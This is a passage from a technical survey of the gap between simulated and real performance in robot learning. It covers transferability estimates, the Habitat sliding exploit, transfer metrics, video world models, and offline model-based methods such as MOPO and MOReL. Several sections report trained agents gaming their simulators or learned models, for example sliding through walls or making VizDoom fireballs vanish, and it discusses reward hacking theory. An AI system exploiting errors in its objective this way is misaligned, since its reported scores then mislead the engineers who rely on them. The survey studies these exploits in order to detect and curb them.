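Mouret and colleagues defend the method by arguing that a search confined to accurately simulated behaviours should usually still find a good one. Physicists have studied the motion of rigid bodies since the seventeenth century, they point out, so engineers can predict many physical systems well. In their retrospective, Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis add that they had tried to improve the simulator itself, but none of the three physics engines they tried was noticeably more accurate. With the transferability approach, they found that such engines could be "surprisingly accurate for some behaviors".

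This defence is convincing for a rigid robot with a few motors on a flat floor, but weaker for soft robots, whose bodies bend and stretch. According to *Reality-assisted evolution of soft robots through large-scale physical experimentation*, the rigid-body methods of conventional robotics often do not apply to soft robots. A simulator may then reproduce few behaviours accurately, or no useful ones.

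### Predicting performance in new situations

The same surrogate can also be used when no physical robot is involved. A controller that does well in one situation may fail in another, and testing every controller in every situation is impractical. Pinville, Koos and colleagues treated a small set of situations as the simulation and a large set as reality in *How to Promote Generalisation in Evolutionary Robotics* (2011). They called the method ProGAb, short for promoting generalisation ability.

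They divided the situations, or contexts, into three sets, as machine-learning researchers usually divide their data. Every controller was scored on the training set, which held a single context. One controller per generation also ran on the whole validation set, and its total score there,

G(x) = Σ F(x, ω), summed over all validation contexts ω,

went into the surrogate's data. Here F(x, ω) is the fitness of controller x in context ω. Inverse distance weighting then predicted G for all the other controllers. The search maximised the training score, the predicted G and a diversity value, defined as the distance to the most similar controller that had already run on the validation set. The third set, the test set, played no part in the search and served only to check the result.

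In one task, a simulated wheeled robot saw two letters one after the other and then had to turn left in a T-shaped maze if they were A and X, and right otherwise. Contexts differed in the size of the maze and in the robot's starting position and direction. Controllers evolved in a single context reached a perfect training score but succeeded in a median of 3 of the 180 validation contexts, compared with 170 for ProGAb's controllers. The single-context controllers had presumably exploited having only one training case by learning movements that fitted that particular maze.

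Pinville and colleagues compared several ways of spending the same computing budget, with 20 runs of each:

| Method in the maze task | Training contexts | Median successes out of 180 validation contexts |
|---|---|---|
| One context, no surrogate | 1 | 3 |
| Fixed random selection | 10 | 80 |
| New random selection each generation, after Jakobi | 10 | 153 |
| ProGAb | 1, plus the surrogate | 170 |

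Testing every controller in all 180 contexts did clearly worse than either form of random selection, because it used up the budget in only 110 generations. ProGAb also tended to find good controllers sooner. Among the runs that reached at least 150 successes, it needed a median of about 0.4 million evaluations, compared with 1.2 million for the method modelled on Jakobi's. But it was only slightly more reliable, reaching that level in 14 of 20 runs, compared with 12 for the other method.

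On the test set, ProGAb's median fell from 170 to 150 successes, a difference that was not statistically significant. This was a mild test, since the starting positions came from a range half as wide as in the validation set. A second task, in which the robot had to find up to four balls in an arena and carry them to a basket, provided a harder test. Its test set used a larger arena and more starting positions and directions than the validation set. ProGAb's median fell from 2.63 balls to 2.23, while the median for the method modelled on Jakobi's, which drew its training contexts directly from the validation set, fell from 2.13 to 0.74. Direct training on 30 contexts appears to have produced controllers that relied on features of those contexts, while ProGAb used them only through a rough estimate, which gave the search less to exploit.

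ProGAb's surrogate predicted performance itself, which the same research group considered harder to learn than disparity. It could do so because it had far more data than any robot could provide. In the maze task, each of the 10,000 generations ran 200 controllers in one context, for a total of 2 million evaluations, and one controller in 180 contexts, for another 1.8 million. The 1.8 million evaluations, almost half the total, gave the surrogate 10,000 tested controllers to learn from, compared with about 11 for the quadruped's surrogate.

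An average cannot fall outside the range of its data, but that limit also matters less here. The lowest possible score is success in zero contexts, and since early controllers are usually very poor, the data soon include scores near that minimum. Disparity, by contrast, has no natural maximum, so a new exploit can always have a larger disparity than anything in the data.

### Damaged robots and repertoires of gaits

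Koos, Cully and Mouret (2013), in *Fast Damage Recovery in Robotics with the T-Resilience Algorithm*, used the transferability model to help a damaged robot walk. Their six-legged robot had a simulation of its undamaged body. If it lost a leg, any gait that depended on that leg worked in the simulation but failed in reality, so the disparity between the two was high. The surrogate learned to avoid such gaits without identifying which part was broken.

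The robot needed 25 real trials and about 20 minutes in all. The team removed or broke legs and disabled motors, and reported that the method consistently led to substantially better results than local search, a policy-gradient method or an earlier algorithm for damaged robots. That earlier algorithm, by Bongard and colleagues, used about 15 test movements to correct the robot's simulation of itself and then evolved a gait in the corrected simulation, but it did nothing to prevent the gait from exploiting the remaining errors. The robot measured its own progress with an on-board depth camera, so the surrogate could work with less precise data than motion capture provides.

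Damage is a kind of simulator error that can be learned from a few trials. All the gaits that use a missing leg fail for the same reason, so one rule can cover many of them. Simulator flaws that affect each gait differently would need more trials.

The algorithm in *Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire for a Walking Robot* used far fewer trials per gait. In one run it evolved a repertoire of gaits, each of which takes a six-legged robot to a different point within three seconds. A run used 60 trials on the robot and produced a median of 375 gaits, about six per trial. Disparity was the distance between the end points in simulation and in reality. The descriptor recorded whether each foot touched the ground at each moment, and a support vector machine with a linear kernel replaced inverse distance weighting. A linear model can predict a disparity larger than any in its data, which inverse distance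 weighting cannot do, but it is not guaranteed to extrapolate in the right direction.

Cully and Mouret tested 30 gaits from each of five repertoires on the physical robot, choosing the gait with the lowest predicted disparity in each of 30 areas around it. The median distance between the simulated and real end points was 13.5 cm. They consider this acceptable given the robot's size, its loose joints and the precision of its camera, but it is large for movements of roughly 20 to 60 cm. Every run also included some gaits that ended up very far from where the simulation had placed them. These came from regions where the surrogate was inaccurate, so choosing gaits for their low predicted disparity had selected some of the surrogate's worst errors.

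For comparison, the team evolved single gaits towards one target. With about two trials per gait, the same as for the 30 tested gaits of a repertoire, the error was 23.4 cm, compared with 13.5 cm for the repertoire. With 20 trials for one gait, the error fell to 4.5 cm. Neither difference from the repertoire was statistically significant, with only five runs. The results are still consistent with accuracy depending on how many trials fall near the behaviour the robot finally uses. Sixty trials can give rough estimates for hundreds of gaits or good estimates for about three.

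In a separate simulation experiment without the transferability objective, exploits tended to appear where points were hard to reach. Most gaits in the repertoire were sensible, but points directly beside the robot were hard to reach because its controllers could not produce sharp enough turns, and the gaits that reached them mostly exploited errors in the simulator. On the physical robot, with the objective, the surrogate marked many gaits at the edges of the reachable area as unlikely to transfer. It also marked a few patches well inside that area, where the trials had not given the algorithm enough information to find gaits that worked.

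### Later uses

*Optimization of Humanoid Walking Controller* (Oliveira, Doncieux and colleagues, 2013) applied the method to DARwIn-OP, a small humanoid robot. A slight irregularity in its gait can make a two-legged robot fall, so even small simulator errors matter. The search optimised predicted transferability alongside several measures of walking quality taken only from simulation. Cully and Mouret count this among the successful uses of the method on legged robots, none of which needed more than 25 real trials.

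The review of soft robots describes work in which researchers filtered simulated designs for robots built from living tissue, looking for ones that would transfer to reality. They first added noise to the designs' control systems and kept the designs that still worked. They then built some of these, measured how they performed, and used the results in the simulation as constraints on later designs.

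It is unclear whether anyone was still using the original objective in 2025 or 2026, but the problem it addresses remains current. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025), a survey, separates the reality gap (the difference between the simulated and real environments) from the performance gap (the difference in how well one policy performs in the two). In these terms, the transferability approach leaves the reality gap as it is and looks for policies with a small performance gap. *Sim-to-Real Room-Mediated Object-Goal Navigation with ROS 2 and Nav2* (2026) lists random sensor noise, more faithful physics and photorealistic data as the traditional remedies. All of them change the simulation the robot learns in, and none requires a model of where that simulation fails.

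## Navigation agents that slid along walls, and a robot hand: predicting transfer without optimising for it

The transferability approach included its estimate of transfer in the search objective. Two experiments published in 2020, one with a wheeled robot and one with a robot hand, kept real data out of the agents' objective and used it only to judge a simulator or to predict how well policies would transfer.

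### Sliding along walls in Habitat

Habitat is a simulator in which agents move through 3D scans of real buildings. In its point-goal task, an agent starts in an unfamiliar place, receives the direction and distance of a goal, and must stop within 0.2 m of it. A public competition in 2019 ranked agents on this task entirely in simulation. In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2020) asked whether such a ranking would hold when the agents ran on a real robot.

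They used two scores. One was the success rate, and the other was SPL (success weighted by path length), which also measures how direct the route was. For a single run,

SPL = S · ℓ / max(p, ℓ)

where S is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, ℓ is the length of the shortest possible path and p is the length of the agent's path. An agent that reaches the goal by a path twice as long as necessary scores 0.5.

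When an agent in Habitat walked into an obstacle, it slid along the surface instead of stopping. Several other simulators and game engines also allow sliding because it makes control smoother for human users. Agents trained by reinforcement learning used sliding to take shortcuts. Habitat also measured each step as the straight line between its start and end points, so when an agent slid around a corner, the recorded path could pass through the wall. The agent then earned SPL credit for a route that no robot could take. A real robot's bump sensors make it stop on contact, so policies that relied on sliding failed badly on real robots.

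### Nine models in a scanned laboratory

Kadian and colleagues trained nine navigation models, each for 500 million steps, in scans of 72 buildings. Three models received depth images, three received colour images, and three received depth images that another network had estimated from colour. Within each group, one model trained with sliding and exact movements. The other two trained without sliding and with random movement errors that came from measurements of a real robot. One had the errors at half strength and the other at full strength.

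The team then arranged cardboard obstacles into three layouts in a 6.5 by 10 m laboratory, scanned each layout and loaded the scans into Habitat. Every model drove five routes in each layout, three times in the scan and three times on a LoCoBot, a small wheeled robot. This gave 405 simulated and 405 real runs, and the real ones took 40.5 hours.

To compare the two sets of scores, Kadian and colleagues defined the sim-to-real correlation coefficient, or SRCC:

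SRCC = Σᵢ (sᵢ − s̄)(rᵢ − r̄) / √[ Σᵢ (sᵢ − s̄)² · Σᵢ (rᵢ − r̄)² ]

Here sᵢ and rᵢ are the scores of model i in simulation and in reality, and s̄ and r̄ are the averages over all models. The SRCC is the Pearson correlation between the two sets of scores. It equals 1 if the points (sᵢ, rᵢ) lie on a rising straight line and is near 0 if simulated scores have no linear relation to real ones. It does not measure the size of the reality gap. If three models succeed in 90%, 80% and 70% of simulated runs but only 30%, 20% and 10% of real ones, the SRCC is exactly 1.

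Under the competition's settings, the SRCC for success was only 0.18. All models but one succeeded in nearly every simulated run, while their real success rates varied widely. The team investigated the low correlation and discovered the sliding. They searched for simulator settings with a higher SRCC, trying sliding on and off and eleven levels of movement noise. The models and their real scores stayed fixed, so the search needed no new robot runs. The best setting had no sliding and no noise.

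| | Competition settings | Best settings |
|---|---|---|
| SRCC for success | 0.18 | 0.844 |
| SRCC for SPL | 0.603 | 0.875 |
| Pairs of models ranked in the opposite order, by SPL | 9 of 36 | 5 of 36 |

The competition had also used no movement noise, so the entire improvement came from disabling sliding. Kadian and colleagues suggest their noise model may not match the real conditions.

### What nine models in one room can establish

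A correlation calculated from only nine models is very uncertain. By a standard approximation, the 95% interval is about 0.50 to 0.97 for an SRCC of 0.875, and −0.10 to 0.91 for one of 0.603. These intervals are probably too narrow, because the approximation requires independent models and these nine shared one basic design. The improvement is more believable than the overlap between the intervals suggests, because both correlations come from the same models and the same real runs.

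The team picked the best of 22 combinations of simulator settings and reported its SRCC for the same nine models and room they had used to pick it, which tends to make the result look too good. The bias is probably small here, because the only setting that changed was sliding, and there was a clear physical reason to change it. Still, a test with new models or a second real room would have shown whether the higher correlation carries over. The correlation also depended on the quality of the scan. When the team deleted 5% of the triangles in the scanned surfaces, the SRCC fell by 23%.

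The published averages also suggest how much the agents relied on sliding. In the scanned laboratory, the three models trained with sliding had a mean SPL of 0.77 when it was available and 0.57 when it wasn't. For the six trained without it, the mean fell from 0.63 to 0.50. Sliding made navigation easier even for agents that had never trained with it, but agents that had trained with it lost more when it was removed.

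On the real robot, however, the models trained with sliding did slightly better on average, at 0.61 compared with 0.55. This is weak evidence about sliding itself, because the difference comes mainly from the models with colour images and the groups also differed in movement noise. Although the simulator became better at ranking finished models, the experiment gives no evidence that disabling sliding during training produces better robots.

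A high SRCC also cannot rule out flaws that none of the nine models exploited. If a new agent trained in the repaired simulator found another exploit, its score would rise in simulation but not in reality. The team could not detect this from the old correlation, so they would have to run the new agent on the robot and recalculate.

*What Do We Learn from a Large-Scale Study of Pre-Trained Visual Representations* (Silwal, Yadav and colleagues, 2023) later used the same measure to compare five networks that process images for a robot policy. Its 348 experiments included more than 110 hours on real robots. Across four tasks with robot arms and fingers, a general simulated benchmark had an SRCC of −0.475 with real results, while simulations built to match the real tasks reached 0.895.

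Part of that higher figure reflects differences between tasks. Reaching for a point was easy in both simulation and reality, and pushing a cube was hard in both, which raises the correlation regardless of which network is better. The correlations for each task separately, calculated from the published success rates, range from about 0.66 to 0.79, with only five networks behind each.

In that comparison, the policies tested on real robots had learned from real demonstrations, and those tested in simulation had learned from simulated ones. When Silwal and colleagues moved the policies trained in simulation directly onto the robots, success fell from 70–87% to zero at picking up a bottle and from 80–97% to zero at reaching for a point. The simulations could therefore help to choose a network even though the policies trained in them failed at these tasks on the robots. Policies for navigating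 to a place shown in a photograph transferred much better, and the best succeeded in nine of ten real runs.

*Automatically Improving Simulation Physics for Articulated Objects* (2026) still uses the SRCC, but to judge simulated objects. Each point in its correlation is an object rather than a policy.

### Predicting how a robot hand will perform

Zhang, Plappert and Zaremba (2020), in *Predicting Sim-to-Real Transfer of RL Policies with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, tried to predict transfer without running the new policy on the robot. They worked at OpenAI with a humanlike robot hand that had to turn a block to a series of target orientations. In a harder task, it had to turn a Rubik's cube or one of its faces. The score was the number of successful rotations before the hand dropped the object, up to 50.

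The policies trained in simulations with randomly varied physics. In some training runs, a method called automatic domain randomisation widened the range of variation as the policy improved. Wider variation usually helps transfer, but engineers cannot tell directly from the simulation when it is wide enough.

Alongside each policy, Zhang and colleagues trained a dynamics model, a neural network that predicts what will happen next. It takes the recent states and actions and gives a probability for each possible change in the state, Δs. It had the same architecture as the policy and learned from the same simulated data. The team then tested it on about 500 recordings of real hands handling the block, which could come from older and weaker policies. The transfer metric is the average of

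−log f( Δsₜ | sₜ, aₜ )

over the time steps t of these recordings, where f is the probability that the model gave to the change that really occurred. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.5 adds about 0.7 and a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6, so a lower metric means better predictions. If the simulated training data resemble the real hand closely enough for the dynamics model to predict it, the policy that learned from those data should cope with it too.

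The metric therefore rates a policy's training experience, and only indirectly the policy itself. In the transferability approach, by contrast, the disparity came from running the controller itself on the robot.

The team tested eight block-turning policies from three training runs on the real hand, for 20 episodes each. They switched policies every five episodes so that wear on the hand would affect them all equally.

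| Training run | Days of training | Transfer metric | Mean successful rotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 | 80.7 | 1.55 |
| 1 | 3.8 | 61.6 | 3.35 |
| 1 | 5.4 | 59.4 | 3.95 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 58.6 | 3.75 |
| 2 | 5.5 | 58.8 | 3.70 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 73.7 | 1.90 |
| 3 | 5.2 | 59.0 | 3.15 |
| 3 | 5.8 | 63.0 | 2.55 |

Within each run, policies with a lower metric performed better. In run 2, both the metric and performance stayed almost constant even though the range of simulated physics widened. But only the improvement from the first policy of run 1 to its two later ones was statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues say the metric correctly predicted a decline at the end of run 3, but the p-value for that decline is 0.43, so it could easily be chance. Twenty episodes per policy were also too few to show that two policies were equally good.

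The metric also ranked three training methods correctly. Policies trained with fixed physics averaged 2.5 rotations on the real hand, those with a fixed range of variation 5.6, and those with automatic randomisation 25.0. But the metric's value alone predicted performance poorly. One older policy had a metric of 59.4 and completed 30.7 rotations, while the policy with the same metric in run 1 completed 3.95. Another older policy, at 59.5, completed 16.5. Differences in the robot's condition may explain some of this. In a separate test, one Rubik's cube policy averaged from 4.3 to 20.3 rotations, depending on which hand it ran on and how worn and well calibrated that hand was.

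### Training to improve the transfer metric

Zhang and colleagues proposed using the metric to choose simulator variations and decide when to stop training, but they did not train policies to improve it. The metric dipped at the very start of training, which would normally indicate better transfer. They thought this was likely because an untrained policy barely moves the block, which makes the next state trivial to predict. A policy trained to improve the metric could therefore do so by producing simulated data that make prediction easy, without learning to turn the block. Including the training score in the objective would discourage this, but how strongly would depend on the weights given to the score and the metric.

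Fixed recordings also have limited coverage. Suppose a policy learned to wedge the block between two simulated fingers in a way that real fingers don't allow. If no recording contains that position, the model's errors there don't affect the metric, so optimising the metric wouldn't discourage the exploit. It might even favour data that resemble the old recordings over data that help with the task. The transferability approach reduced this problem by testing gaits from the current population during the search. Engineers could record each new policy on the hand and add the recordings to the test data, but this would lose the method's main advantage, that it needs no new robot trials.

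Using the metric to choose among eight policies gives little opportunity to exploit its errors. An automated search through thousands of simulator settings would give much more, even if no policy had the metric in its reward. The search would tend to find settings that suit the 500 recordings and the particular hands that produced them.

### Generated videos as a test environment

Much of the 2025 and 2026 work on predicting robot performance replaces the hand-built simulator with a video world model, a neural network that generates what the robot's cameras would see after each action. The policy reacts to the generated images, and a person or another model judges whether the task succeeded. The whole test environment is therefore a learned estimate. Some researchers also train policies inside such models, but the studies below use them for evaluation.

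*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Google DeepMind, 2025) compared eight versions of a policy for a two-armed robot in a world model based on Veo, the company's video generator. The team checked the model's predictions against more than 1,600 real trials on five tasks. On familiar scenes, the model ranked the policies accurately but predicted success rates that were too low. The team also edited the starting images to add new objects, distractions or backgrounds, then rebuilt those scenes physically. For the strongest policy, predicted and real success correlated at 0.86 across these changes.

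The study also used mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), a measure of ranking errors. Each policy's violation is the largest real difference in success rate between it and any policy that the prediction ranks on the wrong side of it. The MMRV is the average of these violations over all policies. Suppose three policies have real success rates of 20%, 50% and 60%, and the prediction swaps the last two. Those two each have a violation of 0.1 and the first has none, so the MMRV is about 0.067. Swapping two policies with nearly equal real success rates therefore adds little to the MMRV.

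Several groups have reported even higher correlations:

- Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *RoboWorld*, tested eight policies in 4,186 generated videos of 30 seconds each and compared them with RoboArena, a leaderboard of trials on real robots.
- *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) evaluated six policies from the same leaderboard on 90 matched sessions each. Its world model received the policy's sequence of actions in advance, so the policy could not react to the generated images.
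- *PlayWorld* (2026) used 18 policies, deliberately chosen to range widely in quality, with 20 real and 50 simulated trials each.

| Work | Policies | Pearson correlation | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kadian and colleagues, SPL after the repair | 9 | 0.875 | 0.50 to 0.97 |
| *PlayWorld* | 18 | 0.877 | 0.69 to 0.95 |
| *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* | 6 | 0.983 | 0.85 to 1.00 |
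| Jeon and colleagues | 8 | 0.989 | 0.94 to 1.00 |

The intervals use the same approximation as before and again treat the policies as independent. Thousands of generated videos make each policy's score more precise, but the correlation is still calculated from six to eighteen policies. A wide spread in quality also makes a high correlation easier to reach, because it is easier to tell a policy that nearly always fails from one that usually succeeds than to choose between two good ones, as engineers often must before deployment.

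Physics simulators can do about as well on simple tasks. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.96 with the results of 752 real RoboArena tasks in which robots had to pick something up. There were fewer real trials of opening and closing things, and those results were less certain.

The correlation also depends on how the videos are scored. Jeon and colleagues had GPT-4o, a model that can interpret images, rate each video from 0 to 5, with partial credit if the world model broke down after the robot had made progress. The correlation fell from 0.989 to 0.944 when Gemini 2.5 Flash was the judge instead. With plain success rates, it was 0.901 for GPT-4o and 0.876 for Gemini. The team compared these scoring methods on the same eight policies that gave the headline figure, so, as with Habitat's settings, they would need new policies to show that the best-fitting method is also the best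 predictor.

### Imagined successes and missed failures

World models sometimes show events that could not happen. In one of the Veo videos, an object appears from nowhere while the gripper is handling something else. *DreamTrue* (2026) found a more systematic error when it compared generated videos with a conventional simulator, which stood in for reality. In the baseline world models, robots tended to complete tasks even after a failed grasp, which made weak policies look better than they were. The fitted line was

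predicted success = 0.919 × actual success + 0.087

so a policy that never succeeded would get a predicted success rate of nearly 9%. Its own model, trained to follow the robot's actions more faithfully, reduced the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points. When researchers only compare policies, a bias like this may leave the ranking intact. If they trained a policy in the baseline models, it could earn reward for grasps that fail.

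A world model can predict a policy's success rate accurately and still be wrong about why the policy fails. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared seven world models with 6,500 runs in conventional simulators and 400 on a real humanoid robot. It classified each failure as a planning error, such as reaching for the wrong object, or an execution error, such as dropping the right one. On one of the simulated platforms, the models' predictions of how often each kind occurred were off by 16 to 34 percentage points on average. All seven models, including the one that best tracked overall success, also did poorly at predicting which policies would fail at which stage of a task.

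The team also tested pairs of scenes in which a small change, such as moving an object, made a policy much less successful. In 95.2% of cases on that platform, the world models underestimated the drop in success. An engineer relying on them could approve a policy that fails when someone moves the basket it is supposed to fill.

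## Policies trained inside a learned model of the world

Engineers can also use a world model as the training environment. They record real experience, fit a neural network that predicts what follows each action, and train the policy on the predictions. This needs no hand-built simulator and few or no further real trials. But training reinforces any behaviour that scores well in the model, even if it does so only because the model is wrong. Gaps in the recorded data therefore lead to errors in the model that the policy can exploit.

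### A game learned from random play

*World Models* (2018) gives an early example, using a scenario of the video game VizDoom in which monsters shoot fireballs across a room and the player has to dodge them. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 counts as solving the task. The researchers recorded 10,000 rounds of random play and trained a network to predict the next compressed image and whether the player would die. An agent then learned to play entirely inside this network.

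In early experiments the agent found a way of moving that kept the monsters from firing at all in some rounds. It could also make a fireball vanish as it began to form by moving in a certain way. Neither trick works in the real game. The agent had access to the network's internal state, which made such tricks easier to find.

The researchers' remedy was to make the learned game more random. A setting called temperature controls how much its predictions vary.

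| Temperature | Average score in the learned game | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

A random policy scored 210 in the real game, so the agents with nearly perfect training scores had learned nothing useful. At the lowest temperature, the monsters in the learned game never fired, whatever the agent did, so the high scores there reflect a model that was wrong everywhere more than an agent that searched out a particular error. Higher temperatures made exploits less reliable, much as Jakobi's variation between trials did, until the learned game became too hard to learn from. Finding the best temperature required playing the real game, because the worst setting gave the highest training scores.

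### Why training finds the errors

A world model is usually accurate for states and actions that are common in its data. Elsewhere its predictions may be too high or too low. Suppose ten unfamiliar manoeuvres are all worth 5 in reality, and the model's predictions for them range from 1 to 9 with an average of 5. Training picks the one with a predicted value of 9, which is 4 too high, even though the model's average error across the ten is zero.

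An agent that can still act in the real world would try the manoeuvre, receive 5, and add that result to the model's data. Offline reinforcement learning uses only a fixed set of recordings, so this correction never happens.

Small errors also compound, because each predicted state becomes the input for the next prediction. If each step enlarges the existing error by 10% and adds another 1 mm, the total is about 16 mm after 10 steps and nearly 1.2 m after 50. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), an overview of video models, notes that the errors compound along the paths the policy itself chooses. A policy that moves away from the recorded behaviour will therefore usually encounter larger errors at each step and carry them forward.

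Keeping simulated runs short can limit the damage. MBPO, the algorithm in *When to Trust Your Model* (2019), starts each run from a recorded real state and stops after a few steps. For a simulated one-legged robot, the best schedule gradually lengthened the runs from 1 step to 15. Runs of 200 steps produced worse policies, even though the model was accurate enough to predict that far. With short runs, a policy's returns in the model and in the target environment were highly correlated, which suggests the policy wasn't exploiting the model. But MBPO was designed to keep collecting new data as it trained, so its model could be corrected.

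*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a world model as exploitable if one policy does better than another in the model but worse in reality. It proves that when the available policies include a continuous range, exploitation is essentially unavoidable unless the model ranks every policy correctly or values them all equally. Earlier work on reward hacking by Skalse and colleagues showed that for finite sets of policies, an imperfect but unhackable reward function generally exists, but there is no such general guarantee for world models.

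The theorem concerns whether a wrongly ordered pair of policies exists. One such pair makes a model exploitable, even if the two policies are almost equally good and no training algorithm would ever find them. The paper also relaxes the definition by allowing a margin of tolerance, and derives a run length within which a policy can avoid this weaker kind of exploitation.

### MOPO's uncertainty penalty

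Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, proposed paying the policy less wherever the model might be wrong. Their method trains the policy on the reward

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a)

where s is the state, a is the action, r is the predicted reward, u estimates the error in the model's prediction, and λ sets the price of that error. This is a combined objective in which an uncertainty penalty plays the part of the learned estimate.

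The method comes with a guarantee, provided that u is large enough. For every state and action, it must satisfy

u(s, a) ≥ d( T̂(s, a), T(s, a) )

where T(s, a) is the real probability distribution over next states, T̂(s, a) is the model's prediction, and d is a distance between the two. Let S(π) be the return, or total reward, that policy π collects in the model, R(π) its real return, and U(π) the sum of u along its simulated run. All three are averages over many runs and discount later steps by a factor γ between 0 and 1. Then for every policy,

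R(π) ≥ S(π) − λU(π), with λ = γ r_max / (1 − γ)

if rewards never exceed r_max in size. The policy can't do worse in reality than its penalised score.

The proof uses a run that spends its first j steps in the model and the rest in reality. Moving the switch one step later replaces one real transition with a predicted one. This changes the expected return by at most λu for that step, because λ reflects the largest return the policy could still collect. Moving the switch from the first step to the last turns an entirely real run into an entirely simulated one, and the changes add up to at most λU(π).

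A second result follows for the policy π̂ that maximises the penalised score:

R(π̂) ≥ R(π) − 2λU(π) for every policy π

The penalty appears twice because it is subtracted once from π's score in the model, and the model may also underestimate π's score by the same amount. The policy that produced the recordings should have a small U, since the model learned from its behaviour. The new policy should therefore do at least nearly as well as that policy.

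The effect of λ is easiest to see in a small example with invented numbers. Suppose a walking robot has three possible gaits:

| Gait | Return in the model | Total uncertainty | Penalised return, λ = 1 | Real return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary walk | 100 | 5 | 95 | 98 |
| Useful new gait | 130 | 50 | 80 | 125 |
| Leap that exploits the model | 140 | 130 | 10 | 20 |

Without a penalty, training selects the leap. With λ = 1, every penalised return is below the real one, as the guarantee requires, and training selects the ordinary walk, which is safe but worse than the new gait. With λ = 0.5, training selects the new gait, which has a penalised return of 105, against 97.5 for the walk and 75 for the leap. With λ = 0.1, training selects the leap again, at 127 against 125 for the new gait.

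In practice, nobody has a u that is certain to exceed the model's error. Yu and colleagues trained several networks, each predicting an average next state and a spread around it, and used the largest spread as u. They acknowledge that this estimate has no theoretical guarantee. They also tried several values of λ and reported the best final performance, which an engineer with only old recordings couldn't measure.

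### MOReL's halt state

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) divides the model into familiar and unfamiliar regions. If the policy takes an action in an unfamiliar region, the simulated run moves to an artificial state called HALT and stays there, with a low reward of −κ at every remaining step.

To find the boundary, the team trained four networks on the same data and measured their largest disagreement,

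disc(s, a) = max over i, j of ‖fᵢ(s, a) − fⱼ(s, a)‖

where fᵢ(s, a) is the next state that network i predicts. A state and action count as familiar if disc lies below a threshold, which the designer has to choose.

This method has a similar guarantee. A policy's return in the halting model can exceed its real return only by an amount that depends on the model's errors in the familiar region and in the distribution of starting states. The drawback is that the model may halt a good policy. The bound on the resulting loss is proportional to the average of γ^T, where T is the step at which the policy first enters an unfamiliar state. With γ = 0.99, γ^T is 0.90 if T is 10 but 0.007 if T is 500, so a policy that stays in familiar states for a long time loses little. Kidambi and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, no method that learns only from the recordings can do much better.

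Under MOPO, a policy can cross a few uncertain states and return to familiar ones. This is impossible under MOReL, because an unfamiliar action always leads to HALT, whatever its predicted reward. Under MOPO, however, a very large predicted reward can outweigh the penalty.

### Tests on narrow and varied data

Both teams tested their methods on simulated bodies in the MuJoCo physics simulator, which stood in for reality. On D4RL, a standard set of recordings, a score of 0 corresponds to a random policy and 100 to an expert. The averages below come from the scores the teams published for three bodies. BRAC-v, a method without a world model, penalises departures from the recorded behaviour.

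| Source of the recordings | MBPO, no penalty | MOPO | MOReL | BRAC-v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random policy | 14.6 | 20.2 | 38.8 | 13.5 |
| One partly trained policy | 15.3 | 29.4 | 71.8 | 53.0 |
| All data from a policy's training up to a set level | 39.8 | 53.2 | 61.2 | 15.9 |
| Partly trained and fully trained policies | 24.4 | 43.9 | 85.9 | 37.6 |

MOPO scored higher than MBPO in 11 of the 12 combinations of body and data, although results often varied widely between runs. It did much better with the varied data from a whole training process than with data from one partly trained policy. Yu and colleagues suggest that the narrow data contained too few different actions for the model to generalise well. MOReL scored higher on the narrow data (71.8) than on the varied data (61.2), so narrow data is not a problem for every method of this kind.

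Varied data isn't enough either. Kidambi and colleagues compared two data sets of equal size, one from an untrained random policy and one from a partly trained policy. The simulated one-legged robot reached a return of 2,354 with the random data and 3,642 with the other set. A four-legged robot reached 1,001 with the random data and 3,663 with the other set. Random actions may vary greatly, but the robot keeps falling over, so the data contain few examples of fast running.

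The penalty mattered most when the task required the policy to go beyond its data. Yu and colleagues took recordings of a four-legged simulated "ant" running straight ahead and rewarded a new policy for running at an angle of 30 degrees. MOPO achieved a return of 2,531, slightly above the best recorded run's 2,312. The same algorithm without the penalty achieved 19. The penalty made practically no difference (6,406 compared with 6,409) when the data were recordings of a two-legged runner made throughout a training process and the task had not changed.

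The ant results also show the limits of the penalty, which can keep training away from false predictions but can't supply experience that the recorded runs lack. At 45 degrees, MOPO scored 2,571, below the best recorded run's 3,169. It scored 841 at 60 degrees and −503 at 90 degrees.

Kidambi and colleagues also tracked performance during training. Without the halt state, policies for three of the four bodies improved at first but often got worse after a few hundred updates, which is overoptimisation of the learned model. With the halt state, the return in MuJoCo rose fairly steadily, and the return in the halting model never went far above it.

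### When all the models err alike

MOReL relies on disagreement between networks, and later methods in the style of MOPO usually do too, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The networks start with different random weights and are trained on the data in different orders. They learn similar predictions where there is plenty of data, but their predictions tend to scatter where there is little, because nothing there constrains them to match.

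Disagreement between the networks can't reveal a mistake they all share. Suppose five networks predict that a push will give an object a speed between 1.9 and 2.1 m/s, but its real speed is 0.5 m/s. They disagree by at most 0.2 m/s, while their average is wrong by about 1.5 m/s. This can happen if no recording shows the object getting stuck, because all five networks may then extend the same pattern to a case where it fails. Adding more networks of the same design would not necessarily help.

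*The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) measured this weakness in five models that predict compressed descriptions of a scene instead of full images. For actions from a policy trained on the task, disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.678 with the models' actual error. For random actions, the correlation was 0.027, too small to show any relation. During training, a policy may well reach situations where disagreement is no longer informative, and the penalty is needed most in those situations.

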